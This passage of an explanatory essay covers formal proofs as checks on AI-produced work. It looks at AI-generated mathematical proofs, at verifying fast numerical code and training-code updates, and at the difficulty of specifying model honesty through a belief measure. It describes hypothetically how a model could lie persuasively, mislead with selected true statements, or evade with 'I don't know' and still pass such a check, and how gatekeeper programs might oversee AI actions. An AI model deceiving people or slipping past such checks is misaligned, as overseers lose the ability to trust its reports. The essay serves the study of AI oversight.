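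An unreadable solution can also discourage people from looking for a better one. DeMillo and Lipton report that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of this. In September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it calls the practice "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

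Some of this loss can be temporary. Before August, mathematicians had proved that about 42% of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis lie on the predicted line. Claude then raised the proven share to more than 66%. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and a separate proof later reached the same figure by another method. But such review takes time that people may not have. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their own AI agents produced in a few weeks.

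Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, propose that every large proof come with shorter versions suited to what each reader can handle. They admit that some proofs may have no faithful version short enough for a person to understand.

A mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as long as the statement is clear. With AI systems, people may need to understand the system before they can state what should be proved.

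### Three results from AI researchers

Suppose AI agents at a company produce a faster numerical routine, a change to the code that trains models, and a report that a new model is honest. How much could the company learn about each from a checked proof?

The numerical routine is the easiest case, because the slower reference version can serve as the specification. If the routine adds up a list of numbers, the reference is a loop of a few lines that any programmer can read, and nobody has to understand how the fast version divides the work among processor cores. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for translating code between languages.

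An expert still has to decide how closely the results must agree. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to −10¹⁶. Requiring identical results would rule out many fast versions, so the specification should allow a small difference δ:

|fast(x) − reference(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted list x

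A proof of this wouldn't show that the reference is right, that δ is small enough for the intended use, or that the compiled code matches the code in the proof. It also wouldn't show that the new routine is faster, but the company can measure that.

For the training code, only part of the goal has a specification. If a change should make training faster without affecting the result, the old code can again be the reference. If the agent wants to produce a better model, there is no formal definition of "better". But training usually consists of many small updates, which in the simplest case look like this:

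θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L for its error on some examples, and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. A proof could show that the code computes this update correctly and uses only approved data. Tegmark and Omohundro list such proofs as a research goal. A machine-learning engineer could read the specification.

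Suppose the change also removes "low-quality" documents, and the filter happens to discard most reports of AI systems misbehaving. Every update is still correct and all the data is approved. The proof wouldn't show what the model had failed to learn or how this affects its behaviour. To find out, people would have to study the filter and test the trained model, and they would need some idea of what to look for.

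The honesty report is the hardest case, although Tegmark and Omohundro list "never lies" among the requirements that developers could enforce by proof. There is no agreed specification. "Everything the model says is true" is too strict, because an honest model can make mistakes. "The model never asserts what it believes to be false" is closer, but to formalise it, researchers need a way to measure belief. Suppose B(x, p) is a number calculated from the model's internal state that is supposed to show how strongly it believes statement p after prompt x. The specification could then be:

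for every prompt x and every statement p that the model asserts in reply, B(x, p) ≥ 1/2

Many people could read this formula, but only someone who understood how the model represents its beliefs could judge whether B measures them. If B instead measured what the model expects its listener to believe, a model that lies persuasively would pass. So would a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements, or one that answers every question with "I don't know".

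Even with the right measure of belief, B, proving the formula for a large model may not be feasible. Omohundro agrees that direct proofs about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a simple "gatekeeper" program between the AI and the world to check a proof before each action. A gatekeeper can check whether a DNA sequence is on a list, but it would still need B to check whether a sentence is sincere.
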